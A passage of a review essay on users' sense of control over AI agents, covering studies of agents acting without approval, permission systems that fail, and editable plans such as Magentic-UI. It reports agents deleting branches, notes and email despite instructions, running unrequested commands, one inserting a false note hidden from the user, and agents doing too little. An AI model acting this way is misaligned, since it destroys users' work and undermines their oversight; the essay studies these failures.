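The study has other weaknesses as evidence for delegation regret. None of its scales measured regret. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, and the written question asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of the task. All 20 named the unreviewed send, which shows they agreed about the risk, but someone can call a step risky without regretting it. They may also have been looking for such a step, since 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns before they started.

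The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30. Some of the lost trust could therefore be a reaction to weaker work. Pochampally and colleagues reasonably describe the email as adequate on average, but an adequate email is a poor test of a claim about how people feel when the work is good.

Comparing the email with the submission check doesn't isolate a cause either. With the email, OpenClaw took an action that the student couldn't undo, and a professor would in principle read the result. With the submission check, it gave advice that the student could verify before handing anything in. The study's design lists both tasks as irreversible, but the irreversible step in the submission check would have been the submission, which OpenClaw didn't perform. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways and recommend an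 experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately while keeping the stakes the same. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so some of the reaction may have come from seeing the agent act in the outside world for the first time.

The study also had no comparison group. Nobody used a version of OpenClaw that showed the email before sending it, so the study can't establish whether a preview would have restored trust or whether approval prompts are a good remedy. Pochampally and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem, because students objected even though they knew the email was going to a test account. That seems plausible for people sending real emails, but it is less clear for people who have used an agent for months and seen it send a hundred good ones.

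### Trust when the outcome stays correct

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of weaker work by keeping the agent's work correct throughout. The researchers built Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulated situations for testing agents that start work before the user asks, and adapted some of the situations for a study with 30 people. Most were students, and 26 had used agents before. They read records of an agent's behavior over four simulated weeks and imagined being its user. The records varied in whether the agent respected the user's stated preference about asking first or going ahead.

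In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On Day 4, it adds another without asking and reports it afterward. The time is free, and nothing else in the calendar changes.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a 5-point scale when an agent broke a user preference it had previously respected, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went from breaking the preference to respecting it. In records where the agent respected the preference, broke it and then respected it again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though participants rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

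This is better evidence than the email study that good work doesn't make up for acting without permission, but the complaint is slightly different. The user in these records had told the agent in advance how to behave. An agent that adds a session after being told to ask has overreached, whereas the students had never told OpenClaw to wait. Oh and colleagues therefore show that people mind harmless overreach, but they don't show that people mind when they never mentioned approval. Participants were also judging someone else's calendar, and they had to say each time whether the agent should have checked first, which may have drawn their attention to that issue.

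A second part of the study asked people to choose between an agent that followed the user's preference about asking for approval but left something out, and one that did complete work but ignored the preference. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked, despite its incomplete work, in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, they chose the agent that obeyed in only 15.0%. Participants were thus usually willing to give up some quality to be asked, but rarely to avoid an unnecessary question. This matches the complaints on Reddit, few of which were about unnecessary requests for permission. Still, one participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking after the user had told it not to.

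Oh and colleagues also ran 23 combinations of models and harnesses in Proactivity-Gym with simulated users, where the agents often did too little. In 77.21% of cases where the simulated user had told the agent to carry out a task by itself, the agent made no valid attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5, went as far as the user wanted, and no further, on only 52.4% of tasks. Yet the language models used as judges gave it an average of 4.25 out of 5 for trust. A developer who relies on such judges could easily miss a problem that the human participants reacted to strongly.

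### Eager agents and users who stop them

People using commercial agents make the same complaint, though it is often mixed up with others. One of the 31 newcomers whom Shome and colleagues observed was planning a holiday and objected that the agent had never asked, "Do I want one bed or 2?" Others wanted a pause or stop button. The researchers describe both agents they studied, OpenAI's Operator and the general-purpose agent Manus, as over-eager because they tended to act as if users wanted as little involvement as possible. But it is hard to say whether the holiday planner wanted to be asked or just wanted a better room, since the wrong room is also a bad result.

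Participants also disagreed about how much they wanted to be involved. Some wanted a say in the design of each slide, while others were happy for the agent to choose the outline and build the whole deck. One participant was annoyed when Operator asked for a Google Slides login before it had produced anything, and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". Shome and colleagues had no comparison condition, so they can't say whether an agent that asked more questions would have pleased more people than it irritated.

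Developers show their objections by stopping agents as well as by complaining about them. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the coding tool Cursor on 33 open issues in projects they already knew. The developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as editing code or running commands, and in 9% of those with three or fewer. One developer said of an unsuccessful attempt that the agent "took over" and made a mess.

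These percentages are consistent with people becoming uneasy as an agent goes further without checking in, but they don't establish it. A longer response gives the developer more time to press stop, and it may be longer because the agent is struggling. The 39% also comes from few cases. Participants stopped only 11% of all responses, which implies that fewer than 30 of the 269 had more than three actions. The study took place in early 2025 with a much older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most participants were new to Cursor. People used to today's much longer agent runs might not press stop after four actions.

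The clearest harm came from actions developers couldn't undo. The agent made unrequested changes after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code, but Cursor presented these edits as proposals the developer could reject, whereas commands took effect at once. One developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests that nobody had requested, and the log was gone. Another gave up on an issue after a long series of commands had corrupted the working environment. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent had permission.

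Not every unrequested change led to regret. One developer whom Kumar and colleagues observed was pleased that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do".

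## The view that users cannot see which limits hold

Users often try to settle in advance what an agent may do without asking. They write a rule, choose a setting, or get used to an agent that has behaved well so far. On this view, agents seem to go beyond their instructions because the interface doesn't show how strong each limit is or which actions it covers. Users find out when the agent does something they thought they had ruled out.

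### The perceived control contract

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, uses "perceived control contract" to mean the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. People build this boundary from several signals, some of which bind the agent much more firmly than others.

Suppose the user who wants a hotel room relies on four things. A rule in the settings blocks the agent from sending email. The request ends with "don't sign me up for anything". A label on the screen reads "Safe browsing". The agent has booked five rooms before, always with free cancellation.

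If the harness checks the email rule, it can refuse to send a message even when the model requests it. The sentence about signing up is only part of the prompt, so the model may not follow it. The two-word label may stand for a real restriction, but the user can't tell from it what is restricted. The five earlier bookings don't guarantee that the sixth will go the same way. Yet all four lead the user to believe that the agent will book a refundable room and do nothing else.

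Companies that make agents do explain some of this. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code enforces permission rules and the model does not. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. On another page, Anthropic describes that file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who want to block an action regardless of the model's decision to a hook, a check that runs before the agent uses a tool. Someone who hasn't read these pages could reasonably assume that "never delete branches" has the same force in CLAUDE.md as in the permission rules.

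Some limits are hard to predict even for people who read the documentation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, an AI guardrail that allows or blocks actions. Users can't always control these guardrails.

### Four kinds of gap

Yan looked for broken expectations in public problem reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reports concerned the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes, compared the boundary each user had relied on with what the software enforced, and sorted the gaps into four kinds.

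In three episodes, the user understood a control correctly, but the control failed. Yan calls this a broken hard control. A Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from deleting branches, the separate lines of work in a project's history. The tool listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent twice deleted a branch anyway. A contributor to the project reproduced the problem. The program had loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer.

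Another 17 episodes involved unclear enforcement. In these, Yan judged that a control existed and worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user used a documented feature to keep safety rules in a project's subfolders. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular reading tool, but the agent was running in a mode with instructions to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without receiving the rules. One edit put an invisible character into a document, and the user noticed only days later, after the damaged file had reached the backups.

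In five episodes, the user treated a soft instruction as hard, relying on it as if the program enforced it. A Gemini CLI user told the agent to leave recent files alone and to show the old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. Yan doesn't count this as simple disobedience, because the agent could have misread the unpunctuated request.

The other five episodes involved something the user didn't know the agent or its software could do. In one, the software put the user's sign-in email address into the text the model reads, and the address ended up in the records of ten changes to the project. In another, a background history feature woke a display 42 times in one night.

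This view and the view that users are noticing real overreach differ most on unclear enforcement. Even a model that followed every instruction couldn't follow a safety rule it never received.

Yan concludes that most of these failures call for showing people what each control covers, not for making the controls more reliable. That conclusion depends on the disputable split between 17 and 3. In two of the 17 episodes, Codex displayed an outdated history when the user resumed a task, because the program couldn't read a decimal number in its records. The project's developers fixed the fault, so it seems odd to say the feature worked as built. In a third episode, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off the user's permission settings for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. Many users would call that a bug too. Reclassifying all three would still leave 14 episodes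 of unclear enforcement, but better engineering would then be a larger part of the remedy than Yan suggests.

### Six stages where a boundary can fail

An action passes through several parts of an agent before it changes anything. Yan assigned each episode to the stage where the user's boundary failed.

| Stage | What happens there | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent loads the rules that the model reads | 4 | The safety rules in subfolders never loaded |
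| Permission | The program checks the action against rules and approvals | 5 | Gemini CLI listed its deny rules but didn't apply them |
| Interface | The screen or a tool's output informs the user and the model | 5 | Claude Code added a false note about who had changed some files, with an instruction not to tell the user |
| Executor | The command runs | 6 | A command to move folders failed, so the agent ran one that deleted five of them |
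| Saved state | Stored settings and schedules carry over | 5 | A saved copy restored data that the user had filtered out of the agent's view |
| Recovery | The user resumes or restores earlier work | 5 | Codex displayed an outdated history as current |

The stage determines where a fix has to go. For example, a stricter permission setting would not have helped with Claude Code's false note. A second agent working on the task thought the note was an attack and spent extra steps checking the files, which was sensible given what the note contained.

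Hidden limits can also reduce users' control by stopping an agent from doing what they want. In three episodes, the software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorized. Some Codex users had chosen full access and told the agent never to ask for approval, yet it still couldn't delete files when they explicitly asked it to. The only explanation on the screen was "blocked by policy". One user reverse-engineered the application and found that it was following a saved setting instead of the visible one.

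Even a command to stop can cover less than the user expects. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Of the 30 episodes, users' attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the other eight, the user did not try to intervene or the outcome was unknown.

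### How Yan selected the episodes

None of the 30 reports describes a user noticing the problem before the action began. Nine users noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred.

The selection rules account for some of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that people can't see where the limits are. A report qualified only if the agent's action, or a change in the agent's controls, had real consequences. A user who read the settings, noticed the gap and fixed it in time would have had no such incident to report. We can therefore infer little from the zero about how often people catch these problems early.

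Yan chose the episodes for their detail, not to represent all users. A search returned 1,161 GitHub issues, and a script ranked them by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation about control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan screened 106 issues, 90 from near the top of this ranking and 16 from an earlier search, and included 28. New kinds of technical fault were still appearing when Yan stopped reading.

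The counts therefore can't show how often controls fail, or whether one product is worse than another. The evidence also varies by episode. Someone reproduced the problem in 14, but 12 rest on the user's account alone. Yan did all the coding, and no second person checked it.

Most of the people who filed these reports were experienced developers with access to logs and often the source code. Yan suspects that users of consumer agents would find it even harder to tell an enforced rule from a written request, but the GitHub reports can't show whether this is true.

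### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, made a similar mistake in February 2026 despite her expertise. In a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) recounts how Yue told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete email from her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

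Yue's request was almost the same as Emily's. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and her inbox exceeded that limit. OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session to make room, a step called compaction, and apparently lost the instruction to wait.

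Yue treated a soft instruction as a hard one, which she later called a "rookie mistake". The instruction was in the chat, so it could restrain the agent only as long as the model still had it and followed it. The agent's earlier behavior on a small test inbox may have made the instruction seem stronger than it was.

Yue may also have missed a control that would have worked. She sent two differently worded orders to stop, and neither worked. Other users later told her that a plain "stop" message is built into OpenClaw's program. If they were right, her messages went to the model, while a plain "stop" would have gone to the harness.

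Yue also could not be sure which other instructions were in force. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The compaction explanation is plausible but not certain, because it comes from what she and other users posted afterwards.

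### What web agents can reach

Many people who use web agents have never written a rule for one, and they lack the more basic knowledge of what the agent can access and what it will do with the information it finds.

For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. One interviewee asked about the weather and was surprised when the agent began operating the computer, perhaps to change its language. Another wondered whether an agent that logs in once stays logged in. One Reddit poster didn't know whether the agent would use their password to make a payment.

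Several people wanted clearer limits. One interviewee suggested a cap on payments, which a program could enforce. Another wanted something like robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. But visiting programs can ignore robots.txt. Unless an agent version were enforced, it would be another instruction that looks like a firm limit but that the agent can ignore.

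Like the other complaints on Reddit, these posts can't show how common the problems are. Many also describe what people feared an agent might do rather than what one had done.

Uncertainty about limits can also make people feel less in control than they are. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who were familiar with these agents. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared, and some mistakenly believed that an agent could collect internal company files from their laptops. Several had set their own limits by clearing their browsing history, supplying false data or keeping the agent on a separate computer.

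The researchers then built PrivWeb, an add-on that highlights private information on a web page and withholds it from the agent unless the user allows access. They compared it with versions that lacked the notifications or the controls. The 14 people who tried PrivWeb saw less risk to their privacy and felt more in control, without feeling that it took more effort to use.

The add-on's actual protection was less complete. In a separate technical test, its model detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%. Accuracy was 100% for financial information but 72.5% for identity numbers, which PrivWeb treats as equally sensitive. A user who sees the add-on hide a card number could easily assume it is also hiding all other sensitive information.

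### Trust without visibility

Software practitioners understand more about how agents work, but they also report gaps in what they can see. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 62.6% called agents partly or conditionally transparent, 27.1% called them transparent and 8.4% said they weren't.

"Partly transparent" is a vague answer and not necessarily a complaint. In the same survey, 73.0% of the full sample said they fully understood how agents behave. The interviews suggest how people could hold both opinions. Interviewees felt confident about what they could inspect, such as file changes, but less confident about how an agent decides when to ask permission or what it does with their data.

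One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. The agent may have treated each refusal as covering one action, when the interviewee had meant to rule out the whole approach.

Showing people the limits wouldn't solve every such problem. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. The limit was visible and it held, but it was wider than the task, so displaying it more clearly might have made no difference.

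Users can also see what an agent is doing without being able to stop it. Wang and colleagues list limited visibility and insufficient control as separate kinds of failure. Yue saw her email disappearing but couldn't use her phone to stop the agent. The Claude Code user with rules in subfolders had the opposite problem, because nothing on the screen gave them a reason to intervene.

Some people trust agents they can't see into, which is harder to explain if hidden limits always make users uneasy. One practitioner, who wondered which files the tool might be opening, said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." Others trusted agents because they ran them in a controlled environment or relied on their employer's safeguards.

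Their trust may be justified, but many of the GitHub users had also trusted a boundary until it failed. Hidden limits may therefore better explain why users are shocked to discover that an agent has gone too far than why they would constantly feel that it might.

More disclosure may not help much if people don't read it. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One PrivWeb interviewee said of companies' documentation, "as a user, I'm never going to read it". Yet 57.9% of the practitioners wanted lasting records of what agents had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. The researchers recommend making important actions easier to find instead of simply showing more.

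Yan proposes that when a user delegates a task, the interface show which part of the agent enforces a boundary, what the boundary covers, how long it lasts and what can switch it off. Yan presents this as a requirement that still needs testing. Such a display would have warned Yue that her instruction to wait was only a request, if she had stopped to read the warning. One practitioner in the survey wanted instead to confine agents to selected folders and tools, so that the agents wouldn't need constant attention.

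## The view that handing over action itself weakens the sense of control

One view is that people feel less in control whenever someone or something else performs an act, even if that person or agent obeys them completely. Suppose an agent uses only the folders and tools its user selected, books the refundable hotel room the user asked for, gets approval before paying and does nothing else. On this view, the user would still feel less in control than if they had booked the room themselves. Some unease would therefore remain after designers had dealt with overreach, missing permission and hidden limits.

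### Feeling and judging that "I did that"

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes two levels of the sense of agency, a feeling and a judgment. The feeling is immediate and comes before reflection, as when someone flips a switch and sees the light come on. The judgment is a considered belief, formed after the event, about who caused what.

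A person's judgment that they caused something can differ from their feeling of having done it. Someone who asks a friend to turn on the light may correctly conclude that the light is on because of them, without feeling that they turned it on.

Researchers measure the judgment by asking people to rate how much they caused something. The feeling is harder to measure because asking people about it leads them to reflect, so psychologists look for signs of it in how people perceive time.

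### Intentional binding

People tend to judge a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) named this tendency intentional binding. They measured it in nine people with a Libet clock, an on-screen clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds.

1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their choice, and nothing follows. They report where the clock hand was when they pressed.
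2. In separate trials, the participant hears a tone without pressing anything and reports where the hand was. These two baselines show how far off people are when they time each event by itself.
3. The key press now causes a tone 250 milliseconds later. The participant reports the time of the press in some trials and the time of the tone in others.
4. The researchers subtract each baseline error from the corresponding new error. What remains is the shift that comes from the act having an effect.

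In the table, a plus sign means that people placed the event later than it happened, and a minus sign means earlier.

| Event | Error when it occurred alone | Error when the press caused the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | +6 ms | +21 ms | +15 ms |
| Tone | +15 ms | −31 ms | −46 ms |

The perceived time of the press shifted 15 ms toward the tone, and the perceived time of the tone shifted 46 ms toward the press, for a total binding of 61 ms. After allowing for people's usual errors, the 250 ms gap seemed to last about 189 ms.

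Haggard and colleagues then used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the participant's hand twitch, and played the tone 250 ms after the pulse. This time the shifts were reversed. The twitch seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the gap seemed to last about 308 ms. The researchers concluded that the brain ties intended acts to their effects, and others later used binding to measure the feeling of agency.

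The clock is impractical when people need their eyes for the task. Many later experiments instead ask participants to estimate the time between an act and its effect, and treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

### Help with pointing and flying

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to computer interfaces. It started from Shneiderman's rule that users should feel in charge of a system. In one experiment, 24 people chose one of two targets on a screen, moved the mouse pointer to it and heard a beep shortly after hitting it. Software either left the pointer alone or pulled it toward the nearest target with mild, medium or high strength.

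Participants underestimated the gap before the beep by about 17 ms without help and 16 ms with mild help. They overestimated it by about 10 ms with medium help and 5 ms with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer can help up to some point without weakening the sense of agency, but that the sense of agency drops suddenly beyond that point.

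Of the older experiments, this one best fits the idea of an obedient agent, because people still hit the target they had chosen. But the differences are small beside the variation between participants, and the overall test only just reached significance. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews a similar experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan that fits the view less well. People used a joystick with varying amounts of automation. Binding weakened as automation increased when they missed the target, but not when they hit it, and hitting it is more like using an agent that does what its user wants.

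In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied a more complicated task. Thirteen people, none of them expert pilots, supervised a simulated aircraft and had to steer it away from other traffic. In the least automated condition, they chose a new heading, dialed it in and pressed a button to engage it. Over the next three conditions, the computer took over first the choice, then the dialing as well, and finally the button too. After each maneuver, participants estimated the delay before a message told them whether it had worked. After each block of nine maneuvers, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused them.

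With each increase in automation, the estimated delays grew and the ratings fell. Participants pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, so the button press alone can't explain these results. In the third condition, they did little more than approve a heading that the computer had chosen and entered, much as a user might click "allow" on a form that an agent has already filled in.

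The flight task doesn't isolate the effect of handing over an action, though, because participants also handed over the decision. For example, a user hands over more to an agent that chooses a hotel than to one that only books the hotel the user chose.

### Instructing a computer that obeys

Didion and colleagues tested instructions directly in a paper dated October 2026. They adapted an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person, the leader, pressed a button and another, the follower, responded by pressing a second button. In the original experiment, the leader showed binding for the follower's act, but neither person showed it for what that act caused. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer.

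In their first online study, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said a direction and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the beep but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. The results were the same whether participants chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random.

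The researchers worried that the beep was unrealistic and the square pointless, so they turned the task into a game for a second study, which analyzed data from 47 people. A ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Participants either pressed an arrow key to choose the direction, which the voice repeated, or pressed the space bar to have the computer choose at random. They estimated the time either between the keypress and the voice or between the voice and the ghost's movement. After every 18 rounds, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

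| Measure | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to voice | Binding | Binding |
| Voice to movement | No binding | No binding |
| Rating of having caused the movement | Mostly high | Mostly low |

So choosing the direction changed the judgment but had no detectable effect on the feeling. People gave low ratings even when the computer's random choice earned them points, so winning alone wasn't enough to produce high ratings.

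The ratings are stronger evidence than the binding measure. Didion and colleagues measured binding after adjusting the errors for the real length of each gap, since people tend to overestimate short gaps relative to long ones. If they made this adjustment across all the estimates at once, the adjusted errors must average about zero, so binding in one gap would tend to make it seem absent in the other. The difference between the two gaps is clear, but it is less certain that people felt no agency over the movement.

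The study also had no condition in which participants moved the ghost themselves, so it can't show how much of their sense of control they lost by delegating. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with machines, describes an experiment that offers a closer comparison. Participants had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered other people to act than when they acted themselves.

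### Who programmed the robot

If handing over the act were the main reason people feel less in control, it should matter little who decided how the helper behaves. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot and answer six questions about each, on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. The table gives the ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

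| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, then it acts by itself | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4 |

Autonomy lowered the rating by about 0.9 points when the user had taught the robot. A third party's involvement lowered it by about 2.0 points when the robot wasn't autonomous. Once a third party was involved, autonomy made almost no further difference. So handing over the action lowered the rating, but having someone else determine what the robot would do lowered it more.

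The descriptions also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues told participants that the manufacturer's robot might start chores without a command, and that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught. Some of the gap between 2.5 and 1.5 may therefore reflect unrequested action and the chance to intervene. Nobody used a robot, and the participants were young, mostly women and recruited at one university.

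People didn't always mind a weaker sense of agency, either. They tended to prefer the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but they wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine.

### Whether binding measures agency

The household study relied on ratings, but most of the evidence about the immediate feeling of control depends on intentional binding. Psychologists disagree about whether intentional binding reflects the intention to act or only the perception that one event caused another.

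*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) used virtual reality to measure binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its outcome as closer together in time. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself, then estimated the gap before the outcome. Binding was equally strong when they pressed the button and when they watched the hand, and weaker when the button moved by itself. Yet in a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand, which suggests that binding does not track the sense of agency.

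In *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of ‘Intentional’ Binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) compared people who pressed a key with people whose finger an experimenter pushed onto it. Forced movements had often come as a surprise in earlier experiments, so Kong and colleagues gave a visual cue to make both kinds of press about equally predictable. Voluntary presses produced no shorter time estimates than forced ones, and both produced shorter estimates than a sequence of two outside events with no movement.

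That last finding is a problem for the experiment with the ghost. The gap between key and voice began with the participant pressing a key, while the gap between voice and movement separated two events outside the participant's body. The participant's own movement could explain why only the first gap showed binding, regardless of how people felt about the computer's obedience.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defend the original interpretation. They suspected that Suzuki and colleagues had missed a real difference by mixing short and long gaps, which draws people's estimates toward the average. So they repeated the virtual-reality task with each gap length in its own block. Estimates averaged 271 ms when people pressed the button, 308 ms when it moved by itself and 335 ms when a virtual hand pressed it, as expected if intention drives binding.

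Their explanation for the conflict, the order of the gaps, doesn't seem to hold. When they mixed the gap lengths as Suzuki and colleagues had, pressing the button still produced stronger binding. A closer repeat of the original experiment also failed to reproduce its result, so the two laboratories' findings still conflict.

*Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) offers an explanation of binding that gives intention no special role. People perceive the time of each event imprecisely, so they combine what they perceive with what they expect. If they believe that a key press causes a tone almost at once, they will remember the two as closer together. Tanaka fitted 12 mathematical models to the clock judgments of 76 people, and models of this kind generally did better than simpler ones. On this account, a weaker binding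 effect could simply mean that people expected a longer delay or were less sure about the cause.

Berberian and colleagues have a partial reply, because delay estimates and causal ratings were closely correlated in their study (−0.84 on average). But each person contributed only four pairs of values, and automation changed both measures, so the two could correlate without measuring the same thing.

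Even if binding measures agency, it may not suit studies of AI agents. These experiments used gaps of about two seconds or less, while an agent can take minutes to book a hotel. Limerick and colleagues caution that binding may be less useful for tasks that unfold over longer periods.

### What editing would be expected to change

Ratings are fairly good evidence that delegation weakens people's judgment of agency when they also give up the choice of what happens. The evidence that it weakens the immediate feeling of agency even when the computer follows their instructions is much weaker. Neither result explains why users would say an agent exceeded its instructions, because someone can feel detached from a booking and still know that it is exactly the one they requested.

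The view predicts that editing a workflow should strengthen the user's judgment of having caused the result without changing the immediate feeling of control. A user who changes a plan makes specific, meaningful choices, like the participants who chose the ghost's direction, but the agent still does the clicking. Questionnaires about plan editors can detect the stronger judgment. The flight experiment gives some reason to expect that editing would strengthen the feeling too, since both measures were higher when participants chose the heading themselves.

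Didion and colleagues recommend working on the judgment, and suggest that designers add some friction so that people consider their responsibility before instructing a computer. In their game, people who chose the direction and believed they had caused the movement were right, because the computer always obeyed. A user who edits an agent's plan could form the same belief even if the agent then ignores the edit.

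## The view that visible, editable workflows restore control

The designers of editable workflows want users to have actual control over what an agent does, not just a feeling of control. They argue that a user who types a one-sentence instruction has to foresee every choice the agent will face, and learns what it chose only when the work is done. If the agent lays out its work as steps, the user can object to one step while it is still easy to change, and leave the rest alone.

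Visible, editable workflows are attractive because they seem to address every explanation for the complaint that agents overreach. Deleting a step should prevent overreach, and accepting a plan gives permission for what it contains. Users can see from the steps what to expect, and those who have shaped a plan can more credibly say they caused the result. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, argue that people will need to be involved even when agents are much more reliable, because requests will still be ambiguous and users will still want a say. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, go further, arguing that meaningful oversight means taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, since a finished result hides the reasoning behind it.

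### Agreeing on a plan before the agent acts

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, write code and handle files. One of its designers' examples is an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work.

1. The employee types the request. If it is unclear, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it, such as the one that operates the browser.
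3. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, either in the plan itself or by typing a comment. Nothing runs until they press "Accept Plan".
4. The Orchestrator works through the steps in order, checking each time whether the current step is finished. If it wants to change the plan, it needs the employee's approval again.
5. The employee can pause the work at any point, take over the agent's browser to pick a different seat, and hand the browser back.
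6. Some actions need separate approval. Uploading a file always does and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether to ask.
7. At the end, the employee can check what happened in each step and save the plan for the next shuttle.

Editing the plan helps even when the request is clear. For example, a user who asks for a Surface laptop charger may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it, and can change the plan if it has the agent looking on Amazon.

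An accepted plan also constrains the agent more in Magentic-UI than in Codex, where it is just more text in the prompt. Magentic-UI keeps track of the current step, so it never reaches a step that the user has deleted. But the browser agent can take many actions within one step, and Mozannar and colleagues report that agents often do more than the step's description implies. The plans are also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks they used, so the agent has a lot of discretion within each step.

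On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly when working alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model playing the part of the human. This simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had a person's written plan for solving each question. A second simulated user, with no plans but a stronger model, raised the score to 42.6%. The agents asked the user with the plans for help in only 10% of tasks, so Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human involvement can improve results.

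That conclusion needs some caution because the written plans often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to give it away, but it still did in 6% of the tasks where the agents produced a final answer. In 18% of tasks, the agents produced no answer and the simulated user answered the question itself. The gain was 21.6 percentage points, so much of it could have come from the simulated user's answers rather than from better-guided agents. Mozannar and colleagues call their result a lower bound because real users can step in whenever they like, but they don't usually have a worked solution in front of them. And GAIA scores answers, so it can't show whether a plan keeps an agent within its instructions.

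Twelve people also tried the system for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They gave it an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five said they would like to use it often. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and one said planning with the system was their favorite part from a safety point of view.

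Four participants said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't taken up their changes. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea" and wasn't flexible about an option they had added. The researchers didn't count how often the agent followed users' edits, which would best show how much control the editor gives.

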